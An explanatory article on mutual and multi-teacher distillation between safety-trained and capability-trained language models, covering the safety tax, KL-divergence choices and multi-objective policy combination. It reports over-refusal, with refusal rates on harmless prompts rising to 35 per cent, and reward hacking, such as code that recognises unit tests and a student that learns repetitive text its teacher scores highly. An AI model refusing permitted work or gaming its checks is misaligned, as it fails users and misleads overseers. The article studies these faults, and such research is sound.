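# Mutual distillation between models trained for different objectives

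## Separate specialists and the ways they can teach each other

Mutual distillation, which some researchers call co-distillation, trains two machine-learning models to imitate each other. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities or to reproduce text the teacher has generated. In mutual distillation, each model is teacher and student in turn. The method is of interest for large language models because developers now often train several copies of one model for different objectives and then want to combine their abilities. A copy trained mostly on a single objective is a *specialist*. Suppose one specialist has learned to refuse harmful requests, and another has learned to solve hard mathematics problems and write working programs. If the two then imitate each other, each may pick up the other's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

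### Policies, rewards and distillation

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it does. A *policy* is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In their experiments with Atari video games, the state was the picture on the screen and the actions were the moves a player can make. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The score is a number called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.

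For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or by running generated code against unit tests. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, point out that such rewards are less exposed to the noise and bias of human preferences and of the models used in their place. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and measures how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation (Xu, 2026). Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

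Distillation needs no reward. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, which hold more information than the right answer alone. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) explains that these probabilities may also show which wrong answers resemble the right one. In *off-policy* training, the student imitates fixed examples prepared beforehand. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text itself, mistakes included, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token, so the student learns from the teacher in situations it actually gets into.

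### Why developers train specialists apart

A developer could put every objective into one training run, but gains on one objective often come with lower performance on another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this effect the "see-saw". Zhang and colleagues measured it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's average mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7, while chat fell from 37.9 to 37.0 and instruction-following from 28.7 to 27.6. The drop in chat is weak evidence, since it is smaller than the standard deviation they report for that average. Objectives also don't always conflict, as training on chat alone raised instruction-following to 30.7.

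Training in sequence did clearer damage. The model's mathematics score fell from 52.7 after a first stage of instruction-following to 48.1 after a second stage of chat training. This 4.6-point drop is many times larger than the spread of about half a point in its mathematics scores.

Training on all the domains in one run does not remove the problem. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained the same model with GRPO on four domains, separately and together. The joint run scored lower than the separate runs in mathematics, chat and instruction-following, with a smaller gap in code. Lin and colleagues found that the usual explanation, conflicting gradients, is incomplete. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would most improve a score, so when two tasks have opposite gradients, a step that helps one hurts the other. But the two domains'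 gradients broadly agreed in nine of sixteen controlled runs, and some of those runs still showed substantial damage after the next update. Lin and colleagues trace part of the damage to consecutive updates that undo each other's effect on token probabilities, though the correlation they report is moderate (0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.69).

Training specialists separately is also practical because each domain needs a different setup. Mathematics has checkable answers, software engineering needs a sandbox in which the model can run programs, and creative writing needs a judge with a list of criteria. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MOPD* that specialists can train in parallel, each with its own settings, and that a failed run in one domain doesn't affect the others.

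### The safety tax

Safety training has its own version of the see-saw. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of an "alignment tax" to work from 2021, and that of a "safety tax" on reasoning models to work from 2025. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give an exact definition. Let J(θ) be the average reward that a model with weights θ earns on harmless reasoning tasks, and let θ₀ be the weights before safety training. The tax is then

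max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making reasoning models safer, using five models. SafeChain fine-tunes a model on safe answers from a larger outside model. ThinkSafe fine-tunes it on safe answers that the model wrote itself when instructed to refuse. The paper's own method, OPSA, is a form of on-policy distillation. A frozen copy of the model gets an extra instruction about safety, and the student, which does not get this instruction, learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities on text that the student writes. The table gives the average over five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

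| Model | Before safety training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72 | 39.05 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42 | 66.31 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04 | 84.26 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23 | 59.80 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00 | 69.52 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

The smallest model's scores fell sharply under every method. On Qwen3-8B, SafeChain and OPSA both slightly lowered scores on each of the three mathematics and science tests, but the averages don't show this loss because both methods gained about ten points on one coding test, HumanEval.

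Fu and colleagues attribute part of the tax to off-policy training. When they compared a model with its safety-instructed copy, the two differed most within the first ten tokens of a response, which in effect determine whether the model complies. Fine-tuning on complete answers trains every token equally, including many that have nothing to do with safety. OPSA and ThinkSafe drew on the same prompts, and OPSA scored 3.04 points higher on reasoning on average, which supports the explanation. The comparison is not quite clean, because OPSA also used an instruction that its designers had chosen from thirty candidates for how well it turned unsafe answers into safe ones.

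The size of the safety tax depends on the model and the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Sun and colleagues remove the component of each safety update that points against the reasoning gradient. With this correction, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on general tests rose from 73.35 to 73.84, while a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.50 to 64.82. An earlier method, STAR-1, lowered the same two models' scores to 68.70 and 61.46.

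Gains in competence can also come with losses in safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared two branches of the open model OLMo 3 that start from the same base. On the AILuminate set of hazardous prompts, the reasoning branch gave unsafe answers 15.3 per cent of the time and the instruction-following branch 9.8 per cent. The branches differed in their data and objectives, so Latif and colleagues do not claim that reasoning training caused the gap. They also tested Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, without changing any weights. Unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on at all four sizes, rising from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent in the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent in the largest.

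### Three arrangements

A developer can train two copies of the same starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights), one as a safety specialist and the other as a capability specialist trained with GRPO on mathematics and code. To get both sets of abilities, the developer can then have models imitate one another in at least three ways.

In one-way distillation, the developer finishes training the safety specialist, freezes it, and then uses it to teach the capability specialist. The capability specialist answers harmful and borderline requests and learns from the safety specialist's probabilities for each token. Because the safety specialist is frozen, it cannot pick up the capability specialist's faults. OPSA is also one-way, but its teacher is an instructed copy of the model instead of a separately trained specialist.

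*Several specialists, one new student.* Here the developer freezes both specialists and trains a third model, the student, usually from the checkpoint the specialists started from. This common starting point keeps the student close enough to its teachers at the outset for training to run smoothly. Ma and colleagues call their version multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. A routing rule assigns each prompt to one teacher. In the running example, a request for help with a weapon would go to the safety specialist and an integral to the capability specialist. The student answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the assigned teacher. The student learns from both specialists, but they never learn from each other.

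*Two specialists that teach each other.* In mutual distillation, the safety specialist works on mathematics problems while the capability specialist supervises, and the capability specialist responds to harmful requests while the safety specialist supervises. Both models' weights change, but the models remain separate, as does any further training each receives on its own objective. The specialists may teach each other only after both have finished their separate training, or repeatedly during it. *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, alternating reinforcement learning with mutual imitation. Unlike distillation from frozen teachers, mutual distillation can pass a fault from one specialist to another that will itself teach in the next round.

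All three have precedents. Distillation began as a way of compressing many models into one. Crawshaw recounts how two papers that appeared on the same day in 2015, *Policy Distillation* and *Actor-Mimic*, applied it to game-playing policies. Each trained one expert per game and then a single student to imitate them all. Parisotto and colleagues describe their student as close to expert level on seven of eight Atari games, which is generous, since on two of those seven its best score was under two-thirds of the expert's. Crawshaw observes that information in such work usually travels only from teacher to student. One exception he gives is Distral (2017), in which a shared policy and several single-task policies influence one another during training. In 2017 and 2018, work on "deep mutual learning" and "co-distillation" trained several networks side by side, each using the others' predictions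 as extra targets. Those networks all had the same task, however, whereas specialists by definition have different ones. Multi-teacher distillation of large language models became common in 2026. Xu discusses four model reports that used it between January and April, on MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers for DeepSeek-V4 at more than ten.

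### The faults of specialists

A capability specialist's best-known fault is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A coding model might write a program that recognises the unit tests and returns the expected outputs but fails on every other input. Reward hacking is even easier on tasks without checkable answers, because the judge is fallible. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, direct judging gave the correct verdict on only 58 to 65 per cent of items, depending on the test set. A judge that had learned to write a scoring scheme for each prompt before judging reached 82 to 85 per cent. Safety specialists can also hack their rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score for a whole response invites this, though they do not measure how often it occurs.

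The typical fault of a safety specialist is *over-refusal*, or declining harmless requests. Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused an average of 4.67 per cent of prompts across three harmless sets. Training it with STAR-1, which fine-tunes on 1,000 curated safety examples, raised the rate to 35 per cent. Using SafeChain instead lowered the rate to 2 per cent but improved safety much less. The model's average safety score on two sets of harmful prompts rose from 51.68 to 59.32 with SafeChain, compared with 94.26 with STAR-1. Including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training data reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it. The model trained with Sun and colleagues' own method refused 22.33 per cent of the harmless prompts when the data included such examples and 47.67 per cent when it didn't.

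A student may pick up these faults by imitating its teacher, because it copies the teacher's probabilities whether the teacher is refusing a dangerous question or an innocent one. But the developer chooses the prompts, and a safety specialist that teaches only on plainly harmful requests has few chances to over-refuse. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a safety specialist and a capability specialist distil in both directions, so the evidence has to come from related work on mutual distillation between capability specialists, one-way distillation from safety specialists, and what else a student acquires along with the behaviour it was meant to copy.

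## The imitation loss and what it makes a student copy

To train a student by imitation, a developer needs a number for how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options v, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over all the options. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes it, so there are two ways to compare a teacher T with a student S:

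forward KL = KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it is large when the student almost never does something the teacher often does. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it is large when the student often does something the teacher almost never does.

Suppose someone asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model could give a safe answer (what to keep apart, and why), refuse, or give a harmful answer (instructions for making a toxic gas). Suppose the safety specialist gives these replies with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, and the capability specialist with probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. If the safety specialist teaches the capability specialist, the forward KL is 1.57 and the reverse KL is 1.53, using natural logarithms. The largest term in the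 forward KL comes from the refusal, which the student gives far too rarely, while the largest term in the reverse KL comes from the harmful answer, which the student gives far too often. A student that could match the teacher perfectly would end up with the teacher's probabilities in either case, including the 0.69 probability of refusing. The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, when training stops early, or when there are two teachers.

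### How the teacher scores the student's text

On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL because reverse KL is an average over the student's choices, so it can be estimated from text the student samples. The student writes a response, the teacher scores it, and the training program computes a gap for each token, log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. The program then changes the student's weights to make tokens with a positive gap more likely and tokens with a negative gap less likely.

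*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap acts as a reward. It replaces the score that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm gives to an answer, except that each token gets its own. The average gap over the student's choices is exactly the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher.

If we treat each reply in the example as a single token, the gaps are −0.69 for the safe answer, +2.62 for the refusal and −3.56 for the harmful answer. Probabilities must sum to one, so a reply with a slightly negative gap can still gain probability as a reply with a very negative gap loses it. The safe answer's probability would rise at first for this reason, then fall towards the teacher's 0.30.

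Implementations differ in how many tokens they compare at each position. The *sampled-token* version uses only the token the student generated. It takes little compute and is correct on average, but it is noisy. The *full-vocabulary* version computes the whole sum, which removes the noise from sampling a token but takes a lot of compute. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models as 151,646 tokens. The *top-k* version keeps a short list, often the student's k most likely tokens, and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to one over that list. This introduces a bias because the comparison leaves out every other token.

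The evidence on which version works best is mixed. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares lists of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens on mathematics and finds that the sampled-token version did about as well as the longer lists. Only the one-token list was clearly worse. It always scores the student's most likely token, and a small change in the student can abruptly change which token that is. Meng and colleagues also found little difference for a 4-billion-parameter student, which averaged 40.68 per cent on mathematics tests with the sampled token and 40.73 with the top 16. Adding the sampled token whenever it fell outside the top 16, which removes the bias, raised the average to 45.07. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 19.8 per cent over the sampled-token version from a redesigned comparison.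 Full-vocabulary training is also feasible at scale, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using it with one selected teacher for each response.

All these tests measured reasoning or agentic tasks. The choice of version may matter more for safety. If a capability specialist almost never refuses, the first token of a refusal will rarely appear in its samples and may not be among its top 16 tokens. The full-vocabulary version would still compare the two models on that token at every position.

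### The teacher's text or the student's own

In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the text, and fitting the student to it minimises forward KL. But the direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) tested the source on its own in *Distilling Policy Distillation*. They generated a thousand random grid worlds, small mazes with rewards in some squares, and used the same loss to train students on moves chosen by the teacher, by the student, or at random. Students that chose their own moves needed on average a third as many steps as teacher-driven ones to reach the teacher's full performance. A teacher that nearly always makes the same move visits few squares, so a student following it never sees what the teacher would do elsewhere. Teacher-driven training did better only at matching the teacher on the teacher's own paths.

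Czarnecki and colleagues also found that small changes to the loss can change what the student learns. One variant trains the student to choose actions that have high probability under the teacher, but omits the part of reverse KL that keeps the student's choices spread out. The best policy under that loss always takes the teacher's most likely action. In the example, a student of the safety specialist would refuse every time instead of 69 per cent of the time.

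Another problem is that the usual on-policy update treats the student's text as fixed, although changing the student also changes the text it will write next. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this update is not the gradient of any loss function. The student still converges to the teacher in simple cases, where it stores separate probabilities for every state. But with an ordinary reward added, they constructed a case in which the student cycles forever without converging, because the teacher distinguishes two states that the student cannot. Adding a term that counts future disagreement fixes the problem. Language model training now usually omits this term, and a specialist that imitates a teacher while continuing its own reinforcement learning combines the same two kinds of update.

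Training on the student's own text also has a drawback, because the teacher has to score text unlike its own. Li and colleagues cut off long student solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy exceeded the student's by 0.37 when it took over after about 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.02 after 16,000. Training worked best with a limit of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per response. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000 it became unstable, and the instability began at the ends of the responses.

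### One student with two teachers

Now let one student S learn from two teachers, A and B, with equal weight. Under reverse KL, the loss is

½ KL(S ‖ A) + ½ KL(S ‖ B) = Σ S(v) log [S(v) / √(A(v)B(v))].

The square roots generally don't sum to one, so let Z be their sum and let G(v) = √(A(v)B(v)) / Z. The loss then equals KL(S ‖ G) − log Z. Training cannot change Z, so the loss is lowest when the KL term is zero, which happens when S equals G, the *normalised geometric mean* of the teachers.

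Under forward KL, the loss is ½ KL(A ‖ S) + ½ KL(B ‖ S). The student appears only in the term −Σ M(v) log S(v), where M = ½(A + B) is the ordinary average. That term differs from KL(M ‖ S) by a constant, so the best student is M. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove both results for whole responses and for any number of teachers with any weights. In the example they give:

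| | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teacher | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Capability teacher | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Average (forward KL) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The geometric mean favours the safe answer because it is the only reply to which both teachers give a substantial probability. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the average to a logical "or" and the geometric mean to a logical "and". The average keeps any reply that either teacher makes likely, so the harmful answer's probability can never fall below half of the capability teacher's 0.35. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, so a zero from either teacher makes the result zero, and a near-zero sharply reduces it. If the safety teacher's probability for the harmful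 answer fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, with the difference going to refusal, the average would stay at about 0.18 while the geometric mean would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

The capability teacher has the same effect. It gives refusal a probability of 0.05, which lowers the student's probability of refusing to 0.28, compared with 0.37 under the average. This helps with a question that has a safe answer, but not with a plainly harmful request. Suppose that for such a request the safety teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the capability teacher with probability 0.0001, and that both otherwise comply. A student that matches the average refuses about half the time, while one that matches the geometric mean refuses only 9 per cent of the time. Reverse KL favours the teacher with the more extreme probabilities, which may not be the safer one.

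Di and colleagues prove in general that, under reverse KL, even a teacher with a small weight can push the student's probability of a correct response arbitrarily close to zero. To do so, however, that teacher must itself give the response a tiny probability. In their illustration, there are ten possible responses, an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, and a misleading teacher has weight 0.1. By their formula, the student still gives the correct response a probability of about 0.86 when the misleading teacher gives it a probability of one in ten billion.

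Reverse KL does better when the second teacher spreads its probability evenly over all ten responses. The student then gives the correct response a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.90 under forward KL. Di and colleagues suggest that this is one reason on-policy distillation tends to cause less forgetting. So it matters whether a capability specialist has no particular tendency on harmful requests or a strong tendency to comply.

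These results concern a single choice among complete responses. For text generated one token at a time, the exact reverse-KL solution also depends on what can follow each token, and it gives more probability to tokens with many different continuations. In another illustration by Di and colleagues, an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct first token probability 0.99, and the second teacher gives two tokens equal probability at every step. The expert's continuations are predictable after the correct token and random after the wrong one. By the same formula, the student's probability of starting correctly falls from 0.98 for a one-token response to about 0.85 for 40 tokens and below one half for 68 tokens. The common token-by-token update does not account for what follows, so its target for the first token would stay at 0.98.

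The choice of mean matters more when the teachers disagree more. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), specialists in mathematics, code and instruction-following scored the same student text and disagreed by an average of 0.126 in log probability, or a ratio of about 1.13 between two probabilities. At that level, the two means are almost identical. But the test didn't include a safety specialist, whose probabilities on harmful requests could differ much more from the others'.

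Developers can also avoid averaging. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes raising a token's probability if every teacher rates it higher than the student does, and lowering it if every teacher rates it lower. Where the teachers conflict, the student follows the specialist for that domain, but the update skips the token if this would go against another teacher by more than a small tolerance.

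### Resemblance is not correctness

None of these losses contains a term for whether the teacher is right. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of a flawed teacher by swapping its preferred move for another in a quarter of the states it visited. Students that copied this teacher faithfully scored 2 to 4 points, and those that also learned from the real rewards scored about 6.5. Students reached the undamaged teacher's level of about 7 only when they limited imitation to states where the teacher could expect a higher reward than they could. In a corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other, every copying method failed when the teacher always walked towards the penalty.

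With language models, a teacher's wrong answers matter surprisingly little. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built two sets of 7,000 mathematics problems, one that a student's two possible teachers had both solved and one that both had failed. The table gives the change in the student's average score on six mathematics competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both teachers solved |
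|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The results depended heavily on which teacher was used, but hardly at all on whether that teacher could solve the problems. The two successful teachers had received extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the students apparently picked up a general way of working that those teachers follow even when they get the answer wrong. Part of what the students learned was where to be uncertain. In a further experiment, the R1-Distill-1.5B student learned from a teacher that ranked tokens exactly as the student did, but matched JustRL-1.5B's uncertainty at each position. The student still gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 when it learned from JustRL-1.5B itself.

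Because the imitation loss does not measure correctness, it can do harm. If the student's text already contains an error, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue the text, which may not correct the error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) compared five ways of applying on-policy distillation, from a trained prompt rewriter to full fine-tuning. The students moved closer to the teacher, but their accuracy did not improve and often fell.

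In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a more dramatic failure with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. After training, 99.4 per cent of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. Only 2.1 per cent of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. But when the student wrote long, repetitive text, the teacher gave it high scores, so training made such text more common. This is reward hacking with the teacher's probabilities as the reward. When Cui and colleagues stopped training on answers that reached the limit, the student's average accuracy rose from 10.16 to 13.24 per cent.

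A teacher that behaves well therefore won't necessarily score a student's bad behaviour sensibly. A safety specialist that would never begin a harmful answer might still give high probabilities to the later tokens of one the student has begun. No experiment here tested this, but if it happens, the signal on the first few tokens would be especially important, because they in effect determine whether the model complies.

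Cui and colleagues also found that distillation from JustRL-1.5B raised a student's accuracy on recent competition problems from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. Yet they found no problem that the trained student could solve and the original student could not, when the original was given up to 1,024 attempts. On-policy distillation mostly made the student do more often what it could already do occasionally. That may be enough to teach refusal to a model that already refuses some requests, but it is less promising for giving a safety specialist mathematical abilities it lacks entirely.

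### How much teacher and student must already agree

A higher-scoring model is not always a better teacher. Li and colleagues compared the teacher's and student's 16 most likely tokens at every position and measured the share that appeared in both lists. In successful runs, this overlap rose from about 72 to 91 per cent. The shared tokens carried 97 to 99 per cent of each model's probability, and training on them alone worked almost as well as training on the student's full list. In failed runs, the overlap hardly changed.

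Learning is harder when the student and teacher start too far apart. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of broadly similar ability. The teacher that initially overlapped more with the student produced the better student, and the difference remained even after the overlaps had converged. The researchers could repair a poor match by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 responses written by the teacher. On-policy distillation then started from a higher overlap and reached a higher final score than without this step.

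As well as agreeing with the student, the teacher needs to have something new to pass on. R1-Distill-1.5B learned nothing useful from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same training pipeline. It learned much more from JustRL-1.5B, a copy of itself with extra reinforcement learning, and recovered more than 80 per cent of the difference between their scores, even though the 7B model is slightly stronger than JustRL-1.5B.

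Initial overlap is also a poor guide to which teacher will help most. Across ten pairings, Yang, Tang and colleagues found that students tended to gain more from teachers with less initial overlap, but the correlation was uncertain (0.49, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to 0.95). How closely the two models' uncertainty rose and fell together was a much better predictor, and lower agreement again went with larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.98). The teachers were all fairly close relatives of the students, so the result fits Li and colleagues' view that the models need enough in common for the student to use the teacher's signal but must still differ enough for there to be one.

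Specialists trained from one checkpoint are likely to meet both conditions, at least while they remain similar. But that similarity also makes it easy to undo a specialist's training. When Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier checkpoint, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher, the student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the stronger R1-Distill-7B. A safety specialist that branched off before the capability specialist learned mathematics could have the same effect if it supervised mathematics problems, because its probabilities there would be those of a model without the extra training.

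## Combining single-objective policies in reinforcement learning

Researchers in games and robotics were combining policies long before language-model developers had specialist models. Objectives in games and robotics are easier to study because a designer can write each one as an exact formula, such as how close a robot's speed is to a target or how often the robot hits an obstacle. Experiments can then measure how much worse a combined policy does on one objective in order to do better on another.

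### The trouble with adding rewards

The simplest way to pursue several objectives is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each reward by a weight, adds the results and trains one policy on the total. Its main weakness is that rewards come in arbitrary units. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a choice between three actions.

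| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Reward 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Equally weighted total | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Same total with reward 2 multiplied by ten | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, action 2 is the best compromise, ranking second on both rewards. Expressing reward 2 in units a tenth of the size multiplies its values by ten and makes action 3 the best choice, although the task is the same.

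A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests a problem in which the action is a single number a, and the two penalties are 1 − exp(−(a − 1)²) and 1 − exp(−(a + 1)²). Choosing a = 1 gives penalties of 0 and 0.98, while the compromise a = 0 gives 0.63 on both. The compromise is Pareto-optimal, but its average penalty of 0.63 is worse than the 0.49 for a = 1. Optimising a weighted sum found only the extremes, whatever the weights.

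### How DiME combines policies

The alternative that Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose, *distillation of a mixture of experts* (DiME), combines policies instead of rewards. It uses a *Q-function* for each objective. Q_k(s, a) is the total future reward on objective k that the policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. DiME repeats three steps:

1. Estimate Q_k for every objective under the current policy π.
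2. For each objective, form an improved policy q_k(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k).
3. Fit one new policy to all the improved ones by minimising Σ α_k KL(q_k ‖ π_new), where the weights α_k set the importance of each objective.

Each q_k acts as a temporary specialist, made by tilting the current policy π towards actions that do well on objective k. The temperature η_k controls the tilt. At a low temperature, q_k gives nearly all its probability to the best action, and at a high temperature it hardly differs from π. Step 3 is distillation with forward KL, so the ideal new policy is the weighted average of the q_k. In practice, the algorithm samples 20 or 30 actions in each state and trains the network to make those with high average weight more likely. It also limits how far the policy can move in one round.

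DiME is insensitive to reward scale because it tunes a separate temperature η_k for each objective until q_k lies at a set average KL divergence from π, by default 0.1. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies Q_k by ten, so the tuning raises η_k tenfold and q_k stays the same. With fixed temperatures, DiME would be sensitive to reward scale. Linear scalarisation has only one temperature, η, and its improved policy is proportional to π exp(Σ α_k Q_k / η). Multiplying one reward by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying its weight α_k by ten. Changing η cannot undo this, because η rescales all the rewards together.

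In the three-action example, suppose π starts with equal probabilities and both temperatures are 0.2. Then q₁ gives the actions probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and q₂ gives the same numbers in reverse. Their average is 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37, so the probability of the compromise falls from 0.33 to 0.26. If the temperatures are 1 instead, each q_k stays closer to π, and the probability of the compromise rises slightly to 0.35. When the round is repeated at a fixed temperature of 0.2, the policy ends up choosing actions 1 and 3 half the time each. At 1, it ends up always choosing the compromise. Combining two policies often, after small steps, can therefore produce a quite different policy from combining them once they have moved far apart. Specialists that finish their training before a developer combines them are closer to the low-temperature case.

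With reverse KL, the best fit in step 3 would instead be the normalised geometric mean of the q_k, which is proportional to π exp(Σ α_k Q_k / η_k). This is linear scalarisation with a separate temperature for each reward to correct for its units. At a temperature of 0.2, this policy would give the compromise a probability of 0.45 after one round. Language-model specialists do not have exactly the form q_k, but if they are close to it, on-policy distillation from several of them resembles training on a weighted sum of their rewards, and would have the same difficulty with compromises that no weighted sum favours.

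### Setting the trade-off with KL limits

DiME grew out of multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO), described in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2020). MO-MPO also forms an improved policy q_k for each objective k, but it then fits the new policy to them without weights. The designer sets the trade-off in advance by choosing a limit ε_k on the average KL divergence between q_k and the current policy. If ε_k is zero, q_k equals the current policy and objective k has no influence. If one objective has a much larger limit than another, its q_k can move much further from the current policy and has more influence on the new policy.

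Both methods can handle rewards in different units. The DiME paper gives two reasons for moving the trade-off into the final fit. First, a weight on a policy is easier to interpret than a limit on a divergence. Second, MO-MPO must improve each policy with a method that meets that policy's divergence limit exactly, which many standard algorithms cannot guarantee.

When specialists are trained separately, distillation removes the units of their rewards because the student learns only from their probabilities. But one specialist may have moved much further from the starting checkpoint than the other, through longer training or a weaker penalty for moving away. That distance then affects the trade-off much as the KL limit ε_k does in MO-MPO, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

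Separate training also affects what the probabilities mean. MO-MPO and DiME estimate every Q_k assuming that the combined policy will make all later decisions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that Q-functions overestimate future reward if each is computed as if its own best action will follow. A capability specialist has learned which first steps lead to a correct proof when it writes the rest itself. A student that has also learned from a safety specialist may continue differently and be less likely to reach a correct proof from the same first step.

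### What the DiME experiments found

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested DiME on a simulated human figure that earned reward for walking at 1 metre per second or running at 10, with a penalty on the size of its movements. On both tasks, DiME found better combinations of speed and effort than linear scalarisation, and its range of solutions was similar to MO-MPO's. In individual walking episodes, linear scalarisation produced either high reward with high effort or no reward with no effort, while DiME also produced policies in between.

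Multiplying the effort penalty by ten in the running task did not change DiME's performance at either of two trade-off settings, with three training runs for each. Linear scalarisation with a weight of 0.05 on effort had worked well before the change, but afterwards its policies earned no reward for running.

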